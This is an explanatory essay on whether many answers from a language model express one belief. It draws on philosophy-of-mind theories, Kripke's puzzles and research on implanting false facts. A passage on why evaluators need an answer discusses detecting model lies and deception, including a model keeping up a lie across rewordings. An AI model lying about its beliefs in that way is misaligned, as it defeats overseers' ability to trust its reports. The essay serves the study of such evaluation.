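# Whether one internal state can be identified as a belief across paraphrases and contexts

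## What it means for many answers to express one belief

A belief, as philosophers of mind use the word, is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not involve conviction or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. At any moment, people aren't thinking about most of what they believe. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions and carry out tasks much as if they took things to be true. Researchers dispute whether such systems have beliefs at all, and *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2025) treats this as a largely empirical question. There is also the question of whether many responses express one belief. A model may give matching answers to many wordings of a question and then act on the same answer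 in other tasks. Saying that the model has *a* belief on the matter implies that one thing lies behind all these responses, and that claim needs some justification.

### Cakes and ovens

A user can ask a model what temperature cakes bake at, or reword the question and ask how hot the oven should be before the batter goes in. A user can also ask for code to run a smart oven, or for a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used tasks like these on models they had trained to accept a false figure, 450°F instead of 350°F. An ordinary model might answer 350°F to both wordings, write 350 into the code and estimate a budget that suits ovens at that temperature. Saying that all these answers express one belief could mean three different things.

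The claim that many answers express one belief could be about *content*, which is what is believed about the world. All the answers would then convey that cakes bake at 350°F. The claim could also be about a *state*, a condition inside the system that could cause its answers and actions. It would then mean that a single condition produced all four responses. Or the claim could be about *dispositions*, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 350°F has a set of these, called the *dispositional profile* of that belief, and the claim would mean that the model's responses fit this profile.

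Responses can fit one profile even when only some of them share a content in the strict sense. For example, the content of the bakery estimate is a sum of money and doesn't include the claim that cakes bake at 350°F, although a model with a different temperature for cakes might well have reached a different sum.

Several states can also share the same content. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that a mind stores its beliefs in separate fragments, so that updating one belief need not change others, even closely related ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that, on such a view, a person may have redundant copies of a single belief, each tied to its own associations and inferences. A cook might use one copy to answer a question in the kitchen and another to answer the same question when helping a child with a school project. The answers would agree even though they came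 from different internal states.

Answers that agree in content can still respond differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studies language models that reach the same prediction by different routes: they observe a run of outcomes, read a summary of it, receive a stated rate, or undergo a direct change to their internal activity. The researchers then supplied new evidence and tracked how the prediction changed. In one comparison, they stated the same rate under two questions that have the same correct answer by the rules of probability, and the model's first answers matched. Under one question, no evidence moved the model off the rate. Under the other, the rate carried only as much weight as 54 observations.

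A single state may carry many contents. The standard illustration is a map, where redrawing a mountain farther north automatically changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk from the mountain to an oasis. A reader can take any number of distinct beliefs from that one map. A state may also lack most of the behaviour that normally goes with it. The Stanford entry gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. One can reply that the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed, which is also a disposition. Whether the state really lacks its usual dispositions therefore depends on how many conditions one allows in describing them.

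In the opposite case, a profile has no single state behind it. A famous example is "Blockhead", a machine the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It holds a conversation by searching a gigantic database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. It would answer 350°F to both the direct question about cakes and the reworded one, and use the same temperature in its oven code, but each response would come from a separate entry. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not literally Blockheads, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The example still shows that the right conversation alone is not enough to establish what produced it.

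Some philosophers would say that many answers can express one belief without sharing a single internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Although nobody knows what is in his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

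### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a *weight*. Training sets the weights by having the network predict what comes next in a piece of text, then adjusting them slightly so that the actual continuation would have scored higher. Developers first train the model on internet-scale text, then on sample conversations and human ratings of its replies. After that, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

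Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, follow the words "New Orleans is in" through a language model. Each word or piece of a word becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through the model's layers in order. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, and then a small network reworks each word's list separately. The numbers computed along the way for a particular input are called *activations*. The model uses the last word's list at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next word, high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". The system picks a likely word, appends it to the text and repeats the process to produce longer passages.

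The *context* is everything the model has received before the question, including instructions, any assigned role and earlier turns of the conversation. Each new conversation starts with the same weights and includes nothing from the previous one. When two people ask about cakes in different words, the model uses the same weights to answer both, but its activations differ from the first layer onward.

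### Which state is "the" state

Psychology has an old distinction that fits this machinery fairly well. Eve, in the Open Encyclopedia's example, believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath the belief is *occurrent*: it is active in her mind. The rest of the time it is a *standing* belief, one she has without using it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, carries the distinction over to neural networks. Activations would encode the occurrent attitudes, and weights would encode the ones that are usually idle. (His word for the idle kind is "dispositional", which invites confusion, because an item in storage and a pattern of tendencies are different things.)

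A person's occurrent judgment can diverge from their dispositional belief, as Schwitzgebel (2008) argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. His example is someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. Similarly, the figure 350°F could be active in a language model while it answers a question about cakes but have no matching influence on what it does elsewhere.

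"The internal state" behind the cake answers may therefore mean either something in the weights, which is there whether or not anyone mentions cakes, or a pattern of activations, which exists only while the model processes a particular text.

The ambiguity matters because the two candidates, activations and weights, can be "the same" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* uses the example of three Honda Civics, which are three cars but one model of car, to distinguish a *type*, the kind, from its *tokens*, the individual items of that kind. (These are not the word pieces that engineers also call tokens.) If one user asks about cakes on Monday and another requests oven code on Tuesday, the model goes through two separate runs. The activations of the two runs are distinct events, so they can at most be states of the same kind, and we would have to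 specify how alike they must be to count. With weights, the very same stored condition might contribute to both runs, though it is a separate question whether the weights contain any separable item about cakes. Within one conversation, a single occurrent state could also contribute to several answers, because attention lets later words draw on activations from earlier ones.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a standing belief must be stored in the weights. Researchers usually implant a false fact by training a model on many documents that treat it as true, and they repeat the training for each new fact. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one small model on documents about up to ten thousand invented facts, with each document's fact in a marked slot before the text. They then filled the slot with false facts that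 were not in the training documents. They measured belief as the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the slot. On simple questions, this share rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86. On questions about the fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates, the model came close to models with the false fact trained into them, except when the fact concerned events after the model's original training data ended.

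So similar answers can have different causes. Training has put the fact into one model's weights. The other model's weights give it a general tendency to treat whatever is in the slot as true, and the context supplies the fact. That fact can go unused while the user talks about something else, much like a standing belief, but it is lost when the conversation ends. The models with the fact in their weights also gave it up less often when users pushed back and cited opposing authorities. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it did, which leaves open whether the two cases involve the same kind of state.

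They also raise the question of whose belief it is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists the candidates in the literature: the base model, an *instance* (the model together with one context), or something in between, such as the model while it adopts a persona. A fact in the slot could at best be a belief of the instance.

### Four terms

A *paraphrase* is a rewording that keeps the meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein require any method of reading a model's beliefs to return the same result for the paraphrases "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The correct response to a request for oven code depends on the answer to the question about cakes, but the request is a different task, not a paraphrase of the question.

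A disposition can be present when nothing triggers it, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Philosophers usually associate a belief with dispositions such as assenting to it when asked, being surprised if it turns out false, accepting what follows from it and relying on it in plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the dispositional view of belief in terms of a suite of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Depending on the version, these may include tendencies to form other mental states or to have conscious experiences. Any set of test questions samples only a small part of these dispositions.

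A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that researchers train to detect some property from the model's activations. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers feed the model sentences with singular and plural subjects and train the probe to tell from the activations alone which kind of subject each sentence has. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number, though the model might not use it.

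To find out, researchers use an *intervention*, which means they deliberately change the model's weights or activations to see what else changes. In the grammar example, they remove the information about number and leave the rest alone. If the model's verbs then stop agreeing with their subjects, the model had been relying on that information. In the cake example, if changing one place in the network shifted the direct answer, the code and the budget together, that would suggest a *common cause*, a single state that explains several dispositions.

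### Why evaluators need an answer

People who test models for honesty have to address what counts as a belief, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a common definition, on which a lie is a false statement made by someone who believes it to be false. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, the model is lying if it still believes otherwise. But it may have come to believe the claim sincerely, or it may have learned the words as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. A lie detector should flag the model only in the first case, although its answer would be the same in all three.

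The definition leaves open whether a model must know it is lying in the same context where it lies. Cooney and colleagues require this, but they note that other researchers count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. On the looser standard, a model that answers 350°F in a neutral conversation and 450°F under elaborate instructions is lying when it gives the second answer. On the stricter standard, it is lying only if it still holds the belief behind the first answer when it gives the second.

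Many tests of deception assume that a model holds the same belief across similar contexts, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). The tester infers a belief from one context and labels any contradiction in a similar context as deceptive. Smith and colleagues think the assumption can fail, because some prompts appear to change what the model believes, and the contradictory answer is then honest. They think rewording the question often helps when the aim is only to learn what the model believes in a given context. But a model that is keeping up a lie may give the same false answer to every wording. The tester then has to rely on what the model did in other contexts, which again means assuming that it held the same belief in all of them.

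## How theories of belief count beliefs

A tester who assumes that a model held the same belief in two conversations relies on some idea of what it is to hold a belief. Philosophers have developed four main theories of this. Each defines believing that *p*, where *p* is any claim, such as that cakes bake at 350°F. Defenders of these theories mostly ask whether someone believes *p*, and they seldom give a rule for deciding whether someone has one belief or two. Readers can usually derive such a rule from the definition, but the resulting rules conflict.

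### Dispositions

In 1949 the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that having a belief is being prone to do and feel certain things. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, for example, is prone to say so, object when others deny it, skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn other people off.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defines believing that *p* as matching, closely enough and in the respects that matter, the dispositional profile of that belief. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of its dispositions are behavioural, such as looking in the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, concerning conscious experience, such as feeling surprised to find no beer. Others are cognitive, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary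 or sufficient, but some are more central than others.

People often don't act as their beliefs would suggest. Joe, who is stingy, may know that he has beer but not admit it to a thirsty guest. Schwitzgebel excuses failures like this one, so they don't count against the belief. He doubts that anyone could write a complete rule for which failures to excuse, but the excusable ones tend to occur in a narrow range of circumstances. Joe, for example, goes back to acting as if he has beer once the guest has gone.

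If believing *p* is just matching a profile, then two answers express one belief when both belong to the profile for *p*, however many mechanisms produced them. The cook with two stored copies of the fact about cakes has only one belief about cakes, because nobody can match the same profile twice.

The rule is less clear for closely related beliefs. The profile for "cakes bake at 350°F" overlaps heavily with the profile for "an oven should be at 350°F when a cake goes in". A dispositionalist could count these as one belief or two, and the choice seems to make little difference.

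The count can also fall between zero and one. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ellen took four years of Spanish in high school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Saying that she believes the rule seems fine if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but wrong if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when she speaks.

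In Schwitzgebel's example, Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, and over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. But she feels afraid and suspicious when her son slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. If we say that she switches between two beliefs, Schwitzgebel asks, what does she believe while she is absorbed in a client's account and not thinking about her son?

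Schwitzgebel calls these *in-between* cases, which he distinguishes from uncertainty. A person who is 60 per cent sure of something is unsure of it in every situation, whereas Geraldine is quite confident on each occasion, but her views on different occasions contradict each other. He also holds that once we know all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. On this account, a model that answers 350°F to most wordings of a question and 450°F to a few might have neither one belief about cakes nor two.

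### Superficialism and language models

Schwitzgebel calls his position a form of *superficialism*, the view that facts about belief depend only on what happens at the surface. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he puts both behaviour and conscious experience on that surface, and leaves brain states and low-level architecture below it. Philosophers who count only behaviour have to accept a stranger result. An object made of solid balsa wood, with no inner parts at all, would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like someone who did. (Schwitzgebel grants that no such object is physically possible.)

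Since his own account includes experience, a system with no consciousness could be an in-between believer at best. For such systems he proposes a substitute called *belief\**, with an asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. A language model might have the belief\* that *p* if:

- it consistently outputs *p*, or text to the same effect, when someone asks about *p* directly;
- it frequently does so when *p* bears on something else it is writing;
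- it rarely denies *p*, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- when *p* and its other beliefs\* plainly imply a further claim that matters to the text ahead, it commonly outputs that claim or enters a state that makes the claim easier to output later;
- all this stays fairly stable unless the model meets evidence against *p*.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, and explained that the element has atomic number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and changed its answer to cobalt. He concluded that models of that time had no belief\* about this element, although they were stable enough about Paris being the capital of France. His conclusion is dated, since newer models have overtaken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but one can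 apply the same conditions to any later model.

These conditions fit how people test language models, but they also show where the dispositional account is incomplete. To apply the phrase "text to the same effect", we must already be able to tell when two sentences have the same content. Schwitzgebel also sets no threshold for "consistently" or "rarely", because he thinks an ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. Two evaluators with different purposes could therefore correctly reach different verdicts from the same transcripts.

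### Functional roles

Functionalists, including Hilary Putnam and David Lewis, define a mental state by what typically causes it and what it typically causes in turn. Their favourite example is pain. Pinches, heat and injury tend to cause it, and it tends to cause groaning, disrupted thought and avoidance. Applied to belief, the definition is:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if *x* is in a state that plays the role R<sub>p</sub>.

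R<sub>p</sub> is the *functional role* of the belief that *p*. For example, if *p* is that cakes should be baked at 350, a state S with this role would typically arise from reading recipes or listening to a baker. Together with a wish to bake a cake, S would lead someone to set the oven dial to 350. Together with the belief that the oven is at 450, S would lead them to conclude that the oven is too hot.

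This description of the role mentions a wish and another belief, which need definitions too. Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the mental states together. We first write one long sentence containing everything people commonly accept about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions affect one another. We then replace each mental term with a variable, so that "the belief that cakes bake at 350°F" becomes S₁ and "the wish to bake a cake" becomes S₂. Finally, we put "there are states S₁, S₂ and so on such that" at the front. The resulting sentence mentions only inputs, outputs and causal relations, and to believe *p* is to be in whichever state has the causal relations that the sentence gives for that belief's variable. Philosophers call this procedure Ramsification, after Frank Ramsey.

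The formula does not specify what S is made of, so a pattern of neurons in a person or a pattern of numbers in a computer could play the role. This possibility is called *multiple realisation*, and it is a large part of why functionalism appeals to people who want to allow for minds unlike ours.

The definition doesn't guarantee that only one state plays the role, because "there is a state" means that there is *at least* one. To get exactly one, we would have to add that no other state of *x* plays R<sub>p</sub>. Lewis did something like this, since he took a mental term to name *the* state that fills the role. The definition still can't settle whether a given person or machine has only one such state, because that is a fact about the person or machine.

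More than one state could play the role of the same belief, just as a hospital may have two backup generators, each able to power the whole building when the mains fail. For example, a system might have two states, each of which could produce every answer and action we expect from someone who believes that cakes bake at 350°F.

Functionalists disagree about how many beliefs this system would have because they disagree about what a belief is. *Role functionalists* identify the belief with the condition of having some state that plays the role R<sub>p</sub>, so on their view the system has one belief, realised by two states. *Realiser functionalists* identify the belief with the state that plays the role, so they should count two beliefs with the same content.

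The case is harder if several states share the role. Suppose that one state produces a model's spoken answers about cakes and another produces its oven code. Neither plays the whole of R<sub>p</sub>, but one could count being in both at once as a single state that does. If any combination counts, however, then every system with the right dispositions has a state that plays the role, namely its total internal condition. Even Blockhead would qualify, since having its giant database of replies is a condition of the machine. Functionalists who want "there is a state" to mean more than that the system has the right dispositions need a limit on what counts as a single state. This is one reason to care whether the model's answers have a common cause.

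In *Doxastic Dispositions*, Paterson (2018) defends a dispositional account of belief against functionalism and raises a doubt about counting beliefs by counting underlying states. Because different materials can realise the same disposition, most philosophers no longer identify a *type* of disposition, such as fragility, with one type of physical basis. At most, they identify the fragility of a particular glass with the physical basis in that glass. Paterson argues that even a single disposition of a single object can be multiply realised, so it need not be identical to any particular basis. If he is right, finding two underlying states in a system would not by itself establish that it had two beliefs.

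Functionalism can also distinguish between states that produce the same answer, because a belief's role includes how it changes in response to evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, a model gave the same prediction in response to two questions, but later evidence changed only one of the answers. A functionalist therefore has grounds to say that the two answers came from states with different roles.

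### Stored representations

Representationalists hold that believing that *p* consists in storing a representation with the content *p*, which the mind can retrieve and use when it reasons (summarised in Schwitzgebel 2022, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*). The philosopher Jerry Fodor did much to develop this view. He and others pictured the representation as sitting in a "belief box". The box stands for how the representation interacts with the rest of the mind, so the same representation would be a desire if it interacted in the way that desires do.

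Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective. Imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant has no such standard. They suggest that the internal states of a network trained only to predict text also lack it. These states may represent the world, but they succeed if they help predict the text, whether or not they are true. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give the states truth as a standard, and they can then be beliefs. A model could therefore store both 350°F and 450°F as temperatures for cakes and hold only one of them as a belief.

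On this view, each stored representation that stands in the belief relation counts as one belief. Several answers express the same belief if the system draws on the same stored item to produce them. The cook who stores the fact about cakes twice therefore has two beliefs, whereas a dispositionalist would count one.

People can answer some questions without having stored the answer. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets has probably never stored the fact that there are fewer than 127, but can infer it when asked. Representationalists usually call this a *tacit* belief. Two of them, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, think experiments can distinguish stored beliefs from tacit ones, because inferring an answer should take longer than retrieving it.

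Most of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's arguments against dispositionalism concern explanation. One is that beliefs cause things. A glass doesn't break from fragility alone; something has to hit it. Similarly, a disposition to draw conclusions can't produce a conclusion until some mental event triggers it, and they think the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation. Schwitzgebel answers that explanations with "because" need not name an inner cause. For example, we say that the glass broke because it was fragile, and that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential.

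Another argument comes from a card-sorting experiment of the 1950s. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The correct piles are identical. The difference makes sense if each group's belief about its task is a representation, and the second group's representation contains negations that take extra work to process. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, which describes the result but doesn't explain it.

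Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when their beliefs clash. In a 1959 study, volunteers spent a long time turning knobs and then agreed to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid \$1 to say this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid \$20. The usual explanation is that \$1 was too little to justify lying, so the first group eased their discomfort by coming to believe that the task was fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as a law about how beliefs cause changes in other beliefs, and they apply it to Geraldine. In their account, she has two stored beliefs, one that her son smokes marijuana and one that he doesn't. When the subject comes up, both become active, and she relieves the discomfort by being hard on her friend.

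These results give good reason to think that people have structured representations that help explain what they do. Schwitzgebel allows that a stored representation may explain why someone acts like a believer, but he holds that the pattern of acting and reacting is what makes them one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain the behavior, we should take them to be the beliefs. The disagreement affects the count, because Geraldine has two conflicting beliefs on their view and an in-between state on Schwitzgebel's.

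Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that most beliefs have no standard dispositional profile, because what a person does with a belief depends on everything else in their mind. Socrates believed that his cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. might get up to catch a train or stay in bed. Moore and Botterill think that beliefs like the belief that there is beer in the fridge seem to have a standard profile only because so many people share the same tastes and customs. For the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, they can find little except a disposition to say so when asked, and even that only in someone who wants to be informative. They call this the "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism.

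Their objection applies directly to language models, because much of the testing consists of quiz questions. If the profile for a fact about Napoleon contains little besides answers to questions about it, then agreement across rewordings would be nearly all the evidence available. Schwitzgebel can reply that his profiles also include drawing conclusions. A person who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena should be ready to conclude that he died on an island, and a tester can check for that. But drawing that conclusion also requires believing that St Helena is an island, which is the kind of dependence Moore and Botterill have in mind.

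Schwitzgebel's strongest reply to the representationalists is based on gradual forgetting. In 2002 he was forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily. Later he needed effort, and then a prompt. He expected that he would eventually only be able to pick it out of a list, and after ten years perhaps not even that. His confidence didn't fade smoothly, since he might be certain of the number with one prompt and have no idea with another. If believing depends on a stored item, there must be a moment when this item disappears, unless people never lose such items, but no point in the process looks like that moment.

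Moore and Botterill respond by distinguishing between failing to store something and failing to access it, a distinction they take from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. A half-forgotten name may still be in storage but come to mind only with a hint. In other cases they find conflicting beliefs. One of Schwitzgebel's characters, Antonio, feels sure of a higher power in church but doesn't defend religion in debates. They credit him with a belief that is active in church and gives way to opposing arguments in debates. So they can explain why these cases differ, which a description of someone's dispositions doesn't do. But they concede that having a representation that *p* does not settle what a person really believes, so the number of stored representations no longer gives the number of beliefs.

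Schwitzgebel suspects that counting beliefs is a mistake. Someone who goes to the fridge for a beer might be said to have retrieved "there's beer in the fridge", "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" or "there's Dan's favourite beer in the kitchen". He regards attempts to count the beliefs that people store and access as a pseudo-puzzle that comes from taking the idea of storage too literally. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he also poses a dilemma for representationalists. If they say that any system with the right dispositions thereby stores the representation, their view is dispositionalism under another name. If they specify how storage works, they may be wrong about the facts. For language models, this second option is less of a problem than it sounds, because researchers can examine the model's internals and check.

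### The best interpretation

Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, start from how we make sense of what others do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that on this view a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A system believes that *p* if the best overall interpretation of it includes that belief. The best interpretation is the set of beliefs and desires that makes its behaviour most predictable as that of a rational agent.

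An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. A person who puts a cake in the oven at 450°F may believe that cakes bake at that temperature, or may know that it is too hot and want to ruin the cake. The action fits both explanations, so the interpreter has to find the one that also fits the rest of what the person does.

*AI Wellbeing* presents Dennett's view that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because saying that it believes the room is warm and wants to report this adds nothing to those other explanations.

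Interpretationists, like dispositionalists, can ignore the number of internal states, but they compare whole interpretations rather than counting profiles one at a time. If crediting a system with one belief about cakes predicts its behaviour as well as crediting it with two, they have no reason to add the second. If two interpretations do equally well overall, an interpretationist may have to accept that nothing further decides between them.

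In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because rewording a question slightly can greatly change a model's behaviour. They outline two replies that an interpretationist could develop. One is that every session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so a chess-playing session and a poetry-writing session need not agree. The other is that the model is a single agent with one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open and call for more research on how much changes in the prompt alter a model's plans. They also think representationalists are better placed to make progress, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internals.

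### Nine tests out of ten

Suppose a company gives its kitchen assistant, a language model, ten tests for the belief that cakes bake at 350°F. The assistant answers 350 to a direct question and three rewordings. It marks 450 as wrong in a quiz, corrects a recipe that lists 450, and predicts that a cake would burn at that temperature. It gives an energy estimate consistent with 350 and keeps its answer when a user disagrees. In the tenth test, a user asks for code to run a smart oven, and the assistant sets the cake programme to 450.

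A dispositionalist would want to know why the assistant failed. If the user had supplied a template that already contained 450 and told it to leave the numbers alone, the failure is excusable, and the assistant fits the profile (leaving consciousness aside). Without such an excuse, it fits most of the profile. The share of tests it passes doesn't measure how fully it believes *p*, because some tests are more central than others. Saying that it believes *p* would be reasonable if the company only wants it to answer questions about recipes, but misleading if the company is about to put it in charge of ovens. Either way, it doesn't have a second belief that cakes bake at 450°F, because one line of code falls far short of that belief's profile.

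An interpretationist would probably also say that the assistant believes *p*, and treat the code as a slip. The assistant's behaviour would be perfectly rational if it also believed that this oven runs 100 degrees too cool, but that is a lot to add to explain a single odd result. If the assistant set every programme on that oven exactly 100 degrees too high, attributing the extra belief would start to seem worthwhile, and the assistant would still count as believing that cakes bake at 350°F.

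For a functionalist, the tests don't settle whether the assistant believes *p*. A single state might produce all nine successful answers while having no influence on the code. In that case, the assistant believes *p* if playing nine-tenths of the role is enough. But several states might each produce a few of the answers, so that no single state comes close to playing the role. Whether the assistant believes *p* then depends on whether the combination counts as one state.

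A representationalist's count would depend on what the assistant has stored. The assistant may have one belief that it failed to access while writing code. It may have two conflicting beliefs, one of which is active only when it programs ovens. Or it may have separate entries for different kinds of question. The company could ask the assistant what temperature to bake cakes at just before asking for the code. If the new code uses 350, an access failure becomes more likely. But the assistant might have copied the figure from its own answer, which would now be in the context, so the company would still have to look inside the model.

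## When two sentences express the same belief

The kitchen assistant answered 350 to a direct question about cakes and to three rewordings of it. An evaluator who treats these as four tests of one belief assumes that the four sentences have the same content. If they don't, a model could answer 350 to one and 450 to another without contradicting itself. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1890s about when two sentences have the same content, and it can be unclear even for sentences that look like obvious paraphrases.

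### Two names for one planet

The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and a bright object in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The German logician Gottlob Frege made this puzzle famous. If a name only stands for an object, then replacing one name for Venus with another should not change a sentence's content. Yet people can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus while doubting that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

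John Stuart Mill held that a name only stands for its bearer. Frege concluded that a name also has a *sense*, a way of picking out its object. "Hesperus" picks out Venus by its place in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" by its place in the morning sky, so two sentences that differ only in which of these names they use differ in content.

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, doubted that senses explain such cases. Cicero and Tully were the same Roman, but someone who doesn't know this may agree that Cicero was bald and deny that Tully was. On Frege's view, this person should associate a different description with each name. But most people who know both names could say only "a famous Roman orator" about either, and could still wonder whether Cicero and Tully were one man or two.

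The same problem arises when a tester replaces "Holland" with "the Netherlands" in a question and the model's answer changes. If Mill was right, the model has given conflicting answers to a single question. If Frege was right, the two questions may have had different contents for the model, and its answers may be consistent.

### Pierre

Kripke's own puzzle concerns Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a famous city called Londres and says, sincerely, "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating anything into French. He learns to call the city "London" and says, just as sincerely, "London is not pretty". He never takes back the French sentence, because he assumes Londres is another city.

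To say what Pierre believes, Kripke uses two principles that people normally apply without noticing:

- *Disquotation*: anyone who speaks English normally, and who sincerely agrees to "p" after thinking about it, believes that p. The same goes for French speakers and French sentences.
- *Translation*: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is also true.

The argument then runs as follows:

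1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre has contradictory beliefs. But even if he is a brilliant logician, logic alone could never show him that one of them is false, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to the same city.

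A stronger form of disquotation adds the converse, that anyone who believes that p, and isn't holding back, will be disposed to assent to "p". Pierre has no inclination to assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But we have already concluded that he does, so our own description of Pierre is now contradictory, as well as his beliefs.

Kripke considers four answers and objects to each. We could say that Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, but then he must have changed his mind, and he insists that he hasn't. We could deny that he believes London is not pretty, although his neighbours, who talk about the city just as he does, clearly believe it. Kripke imagines an electric shock that erases everything Pierre learned in France. Pierre would then be exactly like his neighbours, so he would believe that London is not pretty. But destroying someone's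 memories surely can't give them a new belief, so he must have had it before the shock. Denying him both beliefs raises both problems, and granting him both means calling a careful thinker inconsistent.

Kripke leaves the puzzle unsolved. He accepts that we can state all the facts about Pierre without contradiction, by listing the sentences he assents to and how he learned the names. But we can't tell from such a list whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Similarly, an evaluator with a complete record of a model's answers in French and English could be unable to tell whether the model has a particular belief.

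Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, compares Pierre's case with a standard argument against Mill. Lois Lane assents to "Superman can fly" and to "Clark cannot fly", although Superman is Clark. If names only stand for their bearers, as Mill held, then Lois believes that Superman can fly if and only if she believes that Clark can. But her answers suggest that she believes the first and not the second. Philosophers had blamed Mill's view for this contradiction. But almost the same steps produce a contradiction about Pierre without any assumption about what names contribute to content, so Mill's view may not be at fault in Lois's case either.

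Some philosophers think the problem lies in how we report beliefs. In an abstract reproduced by the Logic Museum, Graeme Forbes argues that the puzzle is only about how hard it is to report what a confused person believes. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* goes further and argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre.

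The puzzle can arise even with one language and one name. In another of Kripke's examples, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. In different company, he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. This is the same man, but Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he assumes there are two Paderewskis and agrees that the politician had no musical talent. Peter could therefore give opposite, sincere answers to exactly the same question, depending on whether the conversation had been about music or politics. The same could happen to a language model, so even repeating a question word for word doesn't guarantee that the content stays the same.

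### Sets of worlds and structured contents

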